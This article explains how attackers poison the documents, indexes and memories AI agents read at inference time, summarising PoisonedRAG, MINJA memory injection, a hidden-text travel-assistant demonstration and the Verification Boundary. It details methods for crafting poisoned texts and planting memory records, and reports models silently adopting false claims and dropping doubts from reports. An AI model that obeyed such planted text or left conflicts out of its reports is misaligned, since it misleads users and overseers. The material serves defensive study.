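# Inference-time knowledge supply chains and how attackers poison them

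## What agents read at inference time, and why it is called a supply chain

An inference-time knowledge supply chain consists of the people, websites, registries, indexes and rankings through which a claim reaches an AI agent while the agent is working. An agent here is a system in which a large language model plans, uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, and acts on a user's behalf. Agents read a lot of text that neither their developers nor their users wrote, including software documentation, forum answers, security write-ups and shared knowledge bases. Anyone who can publish where an agent will look can therefore influence what the agent does without breaking into anything. Security researchers call this knowledge poisoning when it is done deliberately.

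### What an agent knows and what it looks up

A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. Parametric knowledge is researchers' term for what the model can state from these weights alone. This knowledge doesn't include events after training ends. The runtime is the software around the model. It feeds the model text, carries out the tool calls the model outputs, and returns the results. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an agent as a loop of this kind in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Inference time is when this loop runs, as opposed to training.

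While the loop runs, the model works from its context window, the text it can take in at once. The window holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the runtime has added since. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common way of adding text. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) describes a standard RAG system as having a knowledge database (the corpus), a retriever and a language model. The retriever selects documents relevant to the query from the corpus, and the model writes its output with those documents in its context. This gives developers fresh and specialised information without retraining. According to the paper, it also widens the trust boundary, because the output is now only as sound as the corpus and the retrieval that selects from it.

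Many agents also have a long-term memory, a store outside the model where they keep records of past tasks for use in later sessions. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents at runtime, separates attacks on the context window, which usually end when the session does, from attacks on memory, which carry over. If an agent copies a false claim from its context into memory, the claim can come back in any later session.

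Suppose a vendor discloses a flaw in a widely used library, and a company's security team asks an agent whether the company's servers are exposed and how urgent the repair is. The agent can read the company's source code and configuration, but its parametric knowledge does not include the flaw because its training ended months earlier. So it searches, and finds the same exploit repositories, demonstration code, issue threads and blog posts that human analysts find in those hours. Park and colleagues describe such sources as timely and detailed but often weakly curated. They add that early in a disclosure, public write-ups may make up most of the evidence an agent can get, while the vendor's guidance and wider confirmation are still missing.

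### How software supply chains work, and how one failed

Programmers have faced a version of this problem for years. Most programs need pieces of other people's code, called dependencies, to run. Naked Security's *How one man silently infiltrated dozens of high-tech networks* (2021) gives the example of facenet, a library that lets a programmer match two images of faces in a few lines of code. Facenet depends on a package called chinese-whispers, which needs jsnetworkx, which needs babel-runtime, which needs regenerator-runtime, and so on. Package managers, the tools that install such code, automatically fetch this whole tree of dependencies from registries, which are public collections like npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Whoever writes, hosts or updates any package in the tree is part of the program's supply chain, and a mistake or malicious change by one of them can affect everyone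 whose software depends on that package.

Several controls emerged in response. Version pinning restricts the package manager to one exact version. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, so comparing hashes reveals any change to the file. A digital signature ties the file to the holder of a particular key. A software bill of materials lists every component in a product, so the owner can quickly find one that is reported to be bad.

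In February 2021, the security researcher Alex Birsan showed how loose versions of such controls can be exploited. Large companies keep packages for internal use in private registries, but the packages' names often appear in code that the companies publish. Birsan uploaded his own packages to the public registries under those names, with higher version numbers. Willison (2021) notes that one setting of Python's installer makes it check both registries and install whichever version is highest. Dozens of corporate systems behaved in a similar way and installed Birsan's package instead of their own. He called the method dependency confusion. Malwarebytes' *Researcher's audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021) reports that it worked against 35 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Tesla, and that Birsan earned $130,000 in bug bounties, the rewards that firms pay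 for reports of flaws.

Birsan worked under bounty rules or prior agreements, and his packages did no damage. They only ran a small script that reported back. He guessed no passwords and, as Naked Security stresses, needed no access to the victims' networks. He published the packages in a public place under the right names, and automatic updates installed them.

### Following one claim

Park and colleagues extended the idea from code to text in June 2026, when they used the phrase "inference-time knowledge supply chain" and cited dependency confusion as an example of the older problem. They argued that an attacker can distort an agent's behaviour through external knowledge alone, even when the code, weights and execution environment are sound. The terminology has not settled. Yang and colleagues distinguish a "data supply chain", which governs what an agent takes in, from a "tool supply chain",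 which governs what it can do. OWASP (2025), a body that publishes widely used lists of software risks, puts the poisoning of runtime components under "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities" in its top ten for agents.

Suppose an attacker wants the newly disclosed flaw to stay open on as many servers as possible, and writes a post falsely claiming that the library's default settings already block the attack. Before the claim can do harm, it has to pass through eight stages: writing, publication, indexing, retrieval, ranking, placement in the context, belief and action.

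The attacker has complete control over what a false write-up says. Park and colleagues spent 30 to 60 minutes on each one for their experiments, and any number of agents can retrieve the same one. Code hosts, blog platforms and forums decide who may post and what their moderators take down, and many let a new account post straight away. The attacker cannot remove the vendor's advisory or somebody else's correct analysis.

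Whoever maintains the collection that the agent searches is responsible for indexing. For the open web, that is a search company, and for a private corpus, it is the team that decides which sites to copy and how often. Publishers have little influence over indexing beyond choosing where to publish. If the company had restricted its corpus to vendor advisories, the post would not have been included, but the agent would have had very little to read on Tuesday morning.

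The agent sends a query to a retriever chosen by its developer. Keyword search looks for documents that contain the same words as the query. Vector search turns the query and the documents into lists of numbers and looks for lists that are close together, so it can find passages with a similar meaning but different words. Park and colleagues ran both kinds of search over 8,651 security write-ups and merged the results into one ranking. An attacker who can only publish documents sees neither the query nor the ranking formula, but can guess most of a query about a new flaw because it will name the library and the flaw's catalogue number, as will any post on the subject. The search system's operator controls how the attacker's post ranks against others, but there may be few others in the first hours after the flaw is disclosed. The ranking formula measures how well a document fits the query,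 so a false document can still score well.

The runtime then places the top passages in the context window. The agent's developer decides how many passages to include and whether to label each with its source. The publisher has no control at this stage, but the post now sits in the same stream of text as the user's request because, as NIST points out, language models do not receive data and instructions through separate channels.

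Park and colleagues record adoption, a more exact term than "belief", when the agent's strategy depends on a claim found only in the poisoned document, which the attacker wrote or altered to mislead. An agent that quotes the post but still tests the servers has not adopted the claim. The model's developer influences adoption through training, and the user influences it through instructions. Adoption also depends heavily on what other information the agent has, such as source code that contradicts the post, knowledge of the library stored in the model's weights, or a second document. The attacker can influence adoption only through the choice of claim, and in Park and colleagues' experiments the outcome depends on whether the agent has any means of refuting that claim.

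The organisation that deploys the agent decides what the agent may do. A person can still catch the error if the agent may only draft a recommendation, but if it may reorder the repair queue by itself, the servers stay open to attack. The attacker cannot set these permissions but can exploit whatever the organisation has granted.

So a publisher fully controls one of the eight stages and has at most indirect influence over the others. That limited control is only partly reassuring, because no party along the way has committed to checking whether the claim is true.

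### Static and runtime chains compared

Yang and colleagues compare the two kinds of chain point by point. They say a dependency "resolves" when the system selects the specific item that will meet the need. The right-hand column below applies the comparison to the Tuesday example.

| | Static chain (software) | Runtime chain (agents) | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of resolution | Build or deployment | Inference | During the agent's search on Tuesday |
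| Kind of dependency | Libraries and binaries | Data in the context, online services, tools | Posts, threads and advisories |
| Shape | One direction, no loops | Loops, since outputs can become inputs | The agent's report enters the company's knowledge base |
| Upstream source | A verified vendor | Whatever source the agent meets at runtime | The author of a blog post |

The last row makes the software side look better than it is, since dozens of companies installed Birsan's packages even though he was not a verified vendor for any of them. The first row needs a similar caution. Yang and colleagues contrast agents with conventional programs whose imports resolve to a specific, fingerprinted file before deployment. That describes a team that pins its versions, but not automatic updates, which Birsan exploited.

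A stronger difference is that a software team can list its dependencies before it ships anything, then inspect and freeze them. Nobody can list an agent's documents in advance, because the selection depends on the query and the agent's reasoning, neither of which exists yet. A bad package also has to execute to do harm, whereas a bad document can do harm if the agent simply believes it, so a file can pass every integrity check and still contain a falsehood. Much of the dispute over remedies is about whether controls built for packages are useful for documents.

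This supply chain can also contain loops, because agents can write to wikis, code repositories and their own memories, and other agents can read what they wrote. A software package, by contrast, does not normally depend on the programs that use it. If the security agent files its mistaken verdict in the company's knowledge base, a second agent may later find it there under the company's name, with no sign that it was based on the blog post.

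### What the attacker can and cannot do

Park and colleagues use a narrow threat model (the set of assumptions about an attacker's powers). They assume only that the attacker can publish on public sources, can anticipate that agents will search those sources, and has time to prepare the text offline. The attacker does not alter the model, the retriever or the execution environment, and has no access to the target system, the agent's session or its private memory. The attack succeeds only if the agent later retrieves the document during normal use and incorporates its claims into its reasoning. In their security setting, the attacker wants the agent to dismiss a real vulnerability, pursue a path that does not exist, or follow a flawed method.

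An attacker in this position publishes content and waits, without knowing whether any agent will ever read it. The defender has no intrusion to detect, because the code, the weights and the runtime are all working as designed.

NIST's taxonomy lists four capabilities that attackers of generative AI can have. Training data control means inserting or changing training samples, model control means changing the weights, and query access means sending inputs to the system. Resource control, the closest to the publisher's position, means modifying documents or web pages that the model will take in at runtime. It is somewhat broader than that position because it also covers someone who hacked the vendor's website and rewrote the official advisory, which requires more access than a publisher has.

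Yang and colleagues define a similar adversary, the "Man-in-the-Environment". The name plays on the man-in-the-middle, who tampers with the channel between two parties. The Man-in-the-Environment leaves the channel intact and publishes deceptive material for the agent to find through it. This adversary does not alter weights, system prompts or hosting, but may publish deceptive tools as well as text, so the concept includes attacks that depend on malicious code.

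### Neighbouring attacks

The same false web page can also poison training data. If a developer scrapes it into a training set, the falsehood may become part of the model's weights and remain there after the page is gone. NIST describes one route, in which attackers buy domains on a dataset's list of addresses and replace the content. When an agent instead reads the page at inference time, its weights don't change, so deleting the page ends the exposure unless an index or memory holds a copy.

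Malicious packages belong to the software supply chain even when an agent installs them, but a single blog post can involve both the software and knowledge supply chains. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an agent searching for conference hotels in Berlin reads a blog post that claims a corporate discount is available, then downloads and runs a Python library that the post suggests. The discount claim arrives through the knowledge chain, and the library arrives through the software chain.

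The distinction that causes the most confusion is between indirect prompt injection and attack by content. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides commands in material that the agent will read, and the agent obeys them. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) argues that an attacker does not need commands, because false, slanted or incomplete information can also mislead an agent. The paper classifies attacks by whether they come directly from the user or indirectly through a document, and by whether they work through instructions or data. Attacks by content come indirectly and work through data.

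His example is a pair of airline-ticket offers. One website sells tickets for £100 and tells the reader to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other sells at the same price and promises to refund 90 per cent after three days to anyone who buys there. The first text contains an instruction meant to override the agent's task. The second contains only a statement, and if it is true, the offer is a bargain for the user. This suggests a rough test for hard cases, which is to ask whether the text would be legitimate if its claims were accurate. An injected command would still be illegitimate, but an attack by content would become ordinary useful information.

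The distinction matters in practice because many defences against injection look for text that gives orders. Schlichtkrull argues that these defences don't work against a plain falsehood, since true and false claims generally look alike on the surface. The post about the library's default settings, for example, contains no orders. Real documents do mix orders and claims, however. A genuine security write-up is full of commands ("check this setting, then restart the service"), and a dishonest one can use both its commands and its claims to manipulate an agent.

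Agent skills are harder to classify. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) defines a skill as a folder that an agent loads on demand, containing an instruction file and sometimes scripts and reference documents. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) criticizes the format for putting prose instructions and executable code in one package, which it says erases the line between describing a capability and running it. A skill that contains scripts clearly resembles a software package, so a poisoned one belongs with malicious packages.

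Many skills contain only text, which makes them harder to classify. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found that 88.5 per cent of 31,132 skills collected from two marketplaces consisted only of instructions. The proportion varies between collections. In the library that *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes, 105 of 163 skills have files in a scripts folder, though not all of those files are executable. A skill without code can still be unsafe, because the agent can write the code itself. *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such skills can lead agents into harmful actions.

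A text-only skill, like a poisoned document, consists only of words, but those words have more authority with the agent. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) contrast skill files with passive documentation, because agents treat the files as operating directives. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, one approval at installation gives a skill's instructions the operator's authority from then on. The blog post in the Tuesday example has no such authority and reaches the agent only as evidence. A text-only skill that misleads through a false statement about the world therefore closely resembles knowledge poisoning, while one that works by giving orders is closer to prompt injection, except that somebody chose to install it.

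## How a false document gets from a public page into an agent's actions

A false document changes what an agent does only if the agent retrieves it and the model then produces the result the attacker wants. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and uses them to build what it describes as the first knowledge corruption attack on RAG systems.

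### Getting into the top five

Write Q for the agent's query and T for a text in the corpus. The retriever turns both into vectors (lists of numbers), using a function f for queries and a function g for texts, and gives each text a similarity score:

s(Q, T) = sim(f(Q), g(T))

Here sim can be the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, or the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The retriever passes the k highest-scoring texts to the model, a step called top-k selection. A single poisoned text P meets the retrieval condition if s(Q, P) is higher than the kth-highest score among the texts already in the corpus.

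Suppose k is 5 and the security agent from the Tuesday example searches to find out whether the library's default settings block the new attack. The scores below are invented.

| Text | Score | Rank before the false post | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum thread asking about the default settings | 0.84 | 1 | 1 |
| Notes in an exploit repository | 0.81 | 2 | 2 |
| The attacker's false post | 0.79 | – | 3 |
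| Security company's blog post | 0.77 | 3 | 4 |
| Vendor's first short notice | 0.74 | 4 | 5 |
| Analyst's test showing that the defaults fail | 0.72 | 5 | 6 |
| Old installation guide | 0.66 | 6 | 7 |

The false post takes third place and pushes out the analyst's test, the only text with evidence against the post. The attacker could not delete the test but has kept the agent from reading it. Any score above 0.72 would have been enough to displace the test. To fill all five places, the attacker would need five posts that each scored above 0.84.

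Genuine texts that score well for the query protect the agent, but few of them exist in the first hours after a disclosure. Corpus size is not part of the condition, so adding a million texts about other subjects would not change the table, because none of them would score near 0.72 for this query.

### What PoisonedRAG measured

The generation condition requires the model to output R, the result the attacker wants, when P is the only text in its context. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a text that succeeds alone is also more likely to succeed alongside others.

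The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeated the query would score very well but would not mislead anyone, so the researchers built each poisoned text from one part that resembles the question and another that states the false answer. In the black-box version of the attack, the attacker cannot read the corpus or query the model or the retriever. This is close to the publisher's position, except that the attacker knows exactly how the user will word the question.

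Zou and colleagues took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three standard question sets and chose a wrong answer for each question. They added five poisoned texts per question to the corpus, and the retriever returned five texts per query. The table shows the share of questions for which PaLM 2, a Google model, gave the attacker's answer under the black-box attack.

| Question set | Genuine texts in corpus | Five poisoned texts added | Exactly one of the five retrieved texts poisoned | Agent, five poisoned texts added |
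|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 48% | 72% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 54% | 58% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 44% | 52% |

GPT-4 did no better, with attack success rates of 97, 93 and 92 per cent when five texts were added. The rates were between 94 and 100 per cent on a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages, so a large corpus gave little protection, as the retrieval condition predicts.

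The researchers also tested the two parts of the text separately. On Natural Questions, texts that only repeated the question always reached the model, but the model gave the attacker's answer 3 per cent of the time. The retriever returned about half of the texts that only stated the falsehood, and the attack succeeded on 69 per cent of questions. On HotpotQA, texts that only stated the falsehood succeeded every time, so an attacker does not always have to tailor a text to the retriever.

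The rates above 90 per cent come from tests in which the attacker supplied five texts and the retriever returned five, so the model received almost nothing but poisoned text. The rates for one poisoned text in five are a better guide to the Tuesday example. A success rate of about half is still high for one text against four, but the other four may not contradict it, since a retriever selects for similarity and a genuine text can resemble the question without containing the answer. Even with no poisoned texts in the corpus, PaLM 2 answered only 70 to 83 per cent of the questions correctly. When Zou and colleagues raised k to 50, genuine texts outnumbered poisoned ones by about nine to one, and the attack still succeeded on 41 per cent of HotpotQA questions, down from 99 per cent. That drop is consistent with the view that poisoning works mainly where evidence is scarce.

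The prompt also helped the attacker because it told the model to answer from the supplied texts and to admit ignorance if the answer was not there. A model that repeated the falsehood was therefore following its instructions. The exact match between text and question helped too. When GPT-4 reworded the questions, the attack's success rate fell to 87, 93 and 79 per cent.

Differences in wording may also explain the agent's lower figures. The agent followed ReAct, a design in which the model alternates between writing a thought, taking an action and reading the result. A ReAct agent writes its own search queries, which can differ from the question that the poisoned texts resemble. This agent could only search the corpus and give a final answer, so its figures measure wrong answers, not harmful actions.

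Some systems grade retrieved texts before using them. Zou and colleagues tested two of these, Self-RAG and CRAG, and the attack succeeded on 73 to 87 per cent of questions. They explain that such systems mainly improve relevance, and the poisoned texts are already relevant. Ordinary testing would not have exposed the poison. A poisoned text was retrieved for 0.3 per cent of 1,000 questions the attacker had not targeted, and it changed none of the answers.

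*PoisonedRAG* used five texts per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricted the attacker to one and reports that its method, CorruptRAG, outperformed existing attacks on several datasets.

### Why a model follows what it reads

On Tuesday morning, the model's weights contain nothing about the new flaw, so nothing in them conflicts with the false post. It is harder to explain why a model would give a wrong answer when its weights contain the correct one.

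*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls a contradiction between the supplied text and the model's weights a context-memory conflict. It distinguishes this from intra-memory conflict, in which contradictory versions of a fact in the training data can make the model's own answers unstable. Facts that change over time or that people dispute should produce intra-memory conflict. For those facts, the model's own knowledge is presumably less likely to override a false document.

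Developers add retrieval to correct knowledge that is missing or out of date, so RAG relies on the model using retrieved text over what it learned in training. One of Zou and colleagues' examples is a false announcement that Tim Cook has left Apple to run OpenAI. It contradicts the model's training, but so would a true announcement of a new chief executive. Training a model to reject all such contradictions would also stop it from using real news.

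Recent models still often choose a document's wrong answer over the correct one they would otherwise give. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used advanced questions in health, economics and psychology that every model had answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time, then showed the models a document arguing for a plausible wrong answer. In a multiple-choice test, the models chose the document's answer in most cases. Across this and two older benchmarks, only about a third of responses mentioned any conflict. The GPT and Claude models kept to their own knowledge most often.

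The models' responses depended on how plausible the documents were. They most readily rejected documents from FaithEval, an older benchmark whose claims are overtly false. The psychology documents misled them most and drew the fewest warnings. Every model was much more likely to keep the correct answer when it flagged the conflict. Luo and colleagues call the most common failure silent adoption, in which the model follows the document without noting a problem.

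This experiment tested the generation condition in newer models and did not repeat *PoisonedRAG*. The researchers put the document directly in the prompt, with no retriever and no competing texts, so their results don't measure how easily a false document reaches these models. The results show that having the right answer is weak protection against a false document. Park and colleagues' Verification Boundary is based on whether an agent can refute a claim, either from training or from evidence at hand.

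Retrieved texts also contradict each other. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) examined how models of that period chose between conflicting texts. They collected web pages on disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and gave each model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no". A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

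Relevance to the question mattered far more than signs of credibility. Adding a line that said the text was about the question substantially raised a paragraph's win rate, while adding scientific references or a more confident tone had little effect or slightly lowered it. However, the prompt told the models to use only the supplied text, and the researchers had not included web addresses or publication dates, so the models often could not tell who had published a page.

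If relevance also makes a text more persuasive, it helps a poisoned text meet both conditions. Zou and colleagues suspected this. In a second version of their attack, software tuned the question-like part of each text to the retriever, which usually improved retrieval. But when exactly one of the five retrieved texts was poisoned, the untuned texts, which contained the question in plain words, did better on all three question sets (48 against 40 per cent on Natural Questions). The tuning also garbled some of the wording, which may account for part of the gap.

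Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, added the source information that Wan and colleagues had left out. They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of contradictory facts about fictional people, places and organisations, and attributed each fact to an invented source. All the models favoured attributed facts over unattributed ones. Overall, they ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Models therefore respond to signs of credibility when a label states them plainly.

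But models often switched to a less credible source's claim when that claim appeared more than once. Schuster and colleagues then trained models to resist this, which cut the repetition bias by up to 79.2 per cent and kept at least 72.5 per cent of the original source preferences. Without this training, most models also chose an answer even when they could have said that the question had none. The models were fairly small by current standards, with at most 72 billion parameters. The source labels in the tests were also always correct, whereas on the open web the author of a false post writes its byline and can falsify it.

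### From a claim to an action

R is a wrong answer in a question-answering system, but it can be a tool call in an agent. The model produces its plans, answers and tool calls in the same way, by continuing the text in its context, so a claim that can change an answer can also change what the agent does.

The Tuesday agent planned to look up the flaw, inspect the company's configuration and then rank the repair. After reading the false post, the model might write that the default settings block the attack. The configuration check would then look unnecessary, so the agent would skip it, though it would have exposed the mistake, and call the ticketing tool to lower the repair's priority.

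In this case, the agent used the correct tool with valid credentials. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker can do harm by changing only a call's arguments, the values passed to the tool, such as an account number or a priority level. They also warn of a failure like the "confused deputy" from older computer security, in which a program with broad permissions uses them on behalf of somebody who has none. Here, the agent edits the repair queue based on a claim from an attacker who cannot edit it.

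Retrieved text therefore serves partly as what Yang and colleagues call a control signal. A person who receives one wrong answer can still doubt it, but an agent that takes ten steps from a false premise produces ten results consistent with it, and a reviewer who sees only the last may find nothing odd.

### Errors that outlast the session

Once an agent copies a false claim into its long-term memory, a search of that memory can return the claim if it matches the query, perhaps weeks later and during a different task.

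In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user can plant such records. Their attack, MINJA, assumes an agent whose users all share one memory bank. The agent stores past queries with the reasoning it produced for them, and when a new query arrives, it retrieves the most similar records as examples. The attacker can only send queries and read the replies.

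In the medical version, the attacker asks about patient A and adds a note claiming that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent reasons from that claim and saves its reasoning to the memory bank, so the attacker never writes there directly. The attacker then repeats the process with shorter and shorter notes, until the query looks normal and the earlier records are enough to produce the same reasoning. When another user asks for A's prescription, the agent retrieves these records and looks up B's.

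Across three agents and four datasets, with GPT-4 or GPT-4o as the model, 98.2 per cent of the attacker's queries produced a malicious record. The agents then followed the attacker's reasoning on an average of 76.8 per cent of later queries about the victim. This rate ranged from 57 per cent for patient records in one hospital database to 98.9 per cent for a shopping agent.

Dong and colleagues attribute the gap between planting and success to similarity, since a stored record usually resembles the attacker's own query more than the victim's later one. Competition for places in memory also matters, as it does in the top-five table. With patient records, success fell from 68.9 to 31.1 per cent as ordinary users' queries rose from 25 to 100. Those queries are short and alike, which probably makes it harder for the malicious ones to stand out. Success stayed above 80 per cent on another medical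 dataset and in the shopping test.

These memory banks started with either no records or four, far fewer than a busy system would hold. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* cites a January 2026 paper on health-record agents that attributes MINJA's figures to idealized conditions. The assumption that users share a memory bank is equally important. Dong and colleagues argue that such sharing is common and that an attacker could hijack an account where memory isn't shared, but hijacking an account would require more access than a publisher has.

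In 2026, the security company Forcepoint demonstrated a route that a publisher could use. According to ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*, the target was a travel assistant with a browser tool and a long-term memory. The attacker creates a page about emergency travel bookings that is likely to rank well in a search, and hides text in it from human visitors. The browser tool downloads the page, and a separate program extracts all its text, including the hidden text, as plain prose. The assistant then stores the hidden claim as a useful fact. When the user later asks for travel help, the assistant retrieves this memory and recommends the attacker's fake company.

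According to TechRadar, the hidden text states that a certain firm is the official emergency booking provider and that the assistant should always recommend it. The first statement is a false claim and the second is an instruction, so the demonstration combines attack by content with prompt injection. Neither news report gives a success rate, so the demonstration shows only that the route exists. MINJA gives numbers for a different route.

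A stored claim also tends to lose the record of its source. In the first session the claim was part of a web page, and a cautious model could have discounted it for that reason. Later it is an entry in the agent's memory, and TechRadar observes that agents treat such entries as their own experience. Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source and a risk score.

### When agents retrieve what other agents wrote

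A false claim can also spread beyond the first agent through the reports and wiki pages it writes. Yang and colleagues use the term "Viral Agent Loop" for the extreme case, in which malicious text causes each agent that reads it to pass it on, like a computer worm that doesn't need a software flaw. An attacker can spread an ordinary falsehood with less effort, because this requires only an agent that does its normal job of writing up what it found.

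Suppose the Tuesday agent's mistaken report is already in the company's knowledge base when a second agent searches for the same flaw on Wednesday and retrieves both the post and the report. Two of its five texts now contain the false claim, and they appear to be independent. *PoisonedRAG* found that going from one poisoned text in five to two raised the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 48 to 76 per cent. The comparison is loose because an attacker wrote both of those texts for the attack, but experiments by Schuster and colleagues also suggest that repetition will help the false claim. The report also carries the company's name, and the models in those experiments favoured institutional sources over individuals.

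The first agent may leave any doubts out of its report. Luo and colleagues compared the models' reasoning with the justifications they gave to users. Gemini and the two open-weight models noted the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in their justifications. If the first agent behaves like these models, its report can state the claim without qualification even though its reasoning contained a warning, and the second agent reads only the report.

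Researchers have measured this stage less than the earlier ones. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. The loop makes repair harder. If the blog platform deletes the false post on Thursday, the report stays in the knowledge base, and any memories and tickets that agents have based on it remain too. Somebody has to find each of them separately.

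## The view that agents adopt what they cannot check

Finding every report and memory that repeats a false claim is slow, so it is far better for the agent to reject the claim on first reading. One view holds that this depends mainly on whether the agent can check the claim. Schlichtkrull argued this at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in November 2025, and Park and colleagues supplied most of the evidence seven months later.

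### Fact-checking as self-defence

Schlichtkrull thinks agents should be open to persuasion, since an agent that ignored what it read would be useless. But agents need a way to decide which pages to believe. He notes that even human experts do no better than chance when they judge deception from surface signs, and that language models can imitate a truthful style. Professional fact-checkers look for other evidence and find out who is making the claim. Schlichtkrull wants agents to do the same, using methods from automated fact-checking, which tries to reproduce the work of organisations such as Full Fact.

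He proposes five steps. The agent first picks the claims worth checking, since each check takes time and money. In the Tuesday example, it would pick the claim that the library's default settings block the attack, because the priority of the repair depends on it. It then searches for evidence beyond the original document, including published fact-checks, which help because misleading claims tend to recur. Next, it practices source criticism by finding out who runs the blog and how reliable it has been. It then weighs the evidence and the source and decides whether to believe the claim. Finally, it explains the decision to the user, who may notice that someone has misled the agent.

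Schlichtkrull adds that agents need a defined behaviour for when they find no evidence for or against a claim, but he does not say what it should be. The claim about the default settings may well be in this position on Tuesday morning.

Schlichtkrull tested part of the procedure on 19 models. He prepared 60 misleading documents, ten each about charities, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. One advertised an investment scheme with high and suspiciously steady monthly returns. Each model received a user's task and one document, and had to say whether it would pass the document on. On average, the models passed on nearly nine in ten. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most cautious and still passed on 61.7 per cent. The models passed on fake charity appeals almost every time. Schlichtkrull finds these especially worrying because people give most just after a disaster, before good evidence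 about a new charity has reached the web.

When Schlichtkrull added a sentence refuting the document, the average fell to 39 per cent. A warning about the source lowered it to 15 per cent, and the two together lowered it to 5 per cent. So models can use a refutation when they have one. But Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations and warnings himself, so he tested how models weigh evidence but not how they search for it. He says current fact-checking systems judge 60 to 65 per cent of real-world claims correctly, so an agent that did its own search would often find no refutation or a wrong one. Every document in the test was also misleading, so the results don't show how often a mistaken warning would lead a model to discard a true document.

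### How Park and colleagues tested security agents

Park and colleagues studied agents that had no ready-made refutation. Most of their tests used capture-the-flag challenges, training exercises in which players find and exploit a flaw planted in a small program. They took 11 from Dreamhack, a Korean training site. Players document these mainly in Korean, so an English write-up has few competitors. The controls were exercises from PortSwigger's training labs, which have plenty of public walkthroughs.

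The researchers wrote false write-ups that looked like ordinary accounts of solving a challenge. The write-ups contained no instructions for the model, so they were attacks by content. Each centred on a false claim, usually about a component outside the challenge's code, that would steer the agent's approach. The researchers mainly tested Claude Opus 4 and the later Opus 4.6, and repeated some runs on GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

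In the "oracle retrieval" setting, the agent received the false write-up in its context along with the challenge files. This removed search from the test and showed only whether an agent that had read the claim relied on it. In end-to-end runs, the agent searched a private copy of the 8,651-document corpus that included the false write-up, and used its tools as normal. Where necessary, correct write-ups of the same challenge were withheld so that they would not compete with the false one.

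They scored adoption as yes or no in each case. In end-to-end runs, they also noted how high the write-up ranked and, if the agent rejected it, why.

With oracle retrieval, both Claude models rejected some of the false write-ups, only Opus 4 adopted others, and both models adopted the rest. Some end-to-end attacks also succeeded, and in those the retriever had ranked the false write-up at or near the top. The attacks that failed often did so because the agent read the write-up and rejected it, so getting a document retrieved was not the main obstacle. Where the false write-up had no rival, every model adopted it in every challenge listed for that model (five for Claude, nine each for GPT-5.3 and Gemini).

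Adoption did damage in three ways across those nine challenges. In four, the agent dismissed a real flaw because it concluded that practical constraints made it harmless, though it accepted that flaws of this type exist. In three, the agent turned to a line of attack that led nowhere, and in the remaining two it pursued the right flaw with a faulty method. The false post in the Tuesday example causes a dismissal. A different post might have sent the agent to search the wrong component, or persuaded it to use a test that always comes back clean. A supervisor would probably find the faulty method hardest to spot, because the agent's plan would name the right problem.

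### The Verification Boundary

Park and colleagues explain these results by what the agent could have used to refute each claim. They write c for the claim, S for the material that the agent can inspect, such as source code and configuration files, and K for the model's parametric knowledge. "Verifiable(c, S)" means that the material can confirm or refute the claim. "Assessable(c, K)" means that the model knows enough to judge reliably whether the claim is plausible. The Verification Boundary then gives each claim a level, L:

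L(c; S, K) = 1, if verifiable(c, S)

L(c; S, K) = 2, if not verifiable(c, S) but assessable(c, K)

L(c; S, K) = 3, otherwise

| Level | Name | Example | Adoption observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code-verifiable | In the end-to-end run of a challenge numbered dh-47, the challenge's own code contradicted the write-up | Near zero |
| 2 | Knowledge-verifiable | A claim about a safeguard in the Redis database, which a newer model knew enough to reject | Depends on the model |
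| 3 | Runtime-dependent | In challenge dh-75, a claim about how a standard Linux library interprets certain network addresses | Near-universal |

A claim's level depends on what it says and on the agent's situation. If the false post had said that the company's own servers have a protective setting switched on, the agent could check the configuration file, so the claim would be at Level 1. The actual post says that the library's default settings block the attack. That claim is at Level 3 if the agent cannot inspect or run the library and its training ended before the disclosure. A model trained a year later on many articles about the flaw might reject the same claim from memory, so for that model the claim would be at Level 2.

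Park and colleagues expect better models to keep moving claims from Level 3 to Level 2 in this way, because training enlarges K. But training adds nothing to S, so if the answer depends on how a particular version behaves on a particular machine, a stronger model without access to that machine is no better able to find it than a weaker one.

### Old and new vulnerabilities

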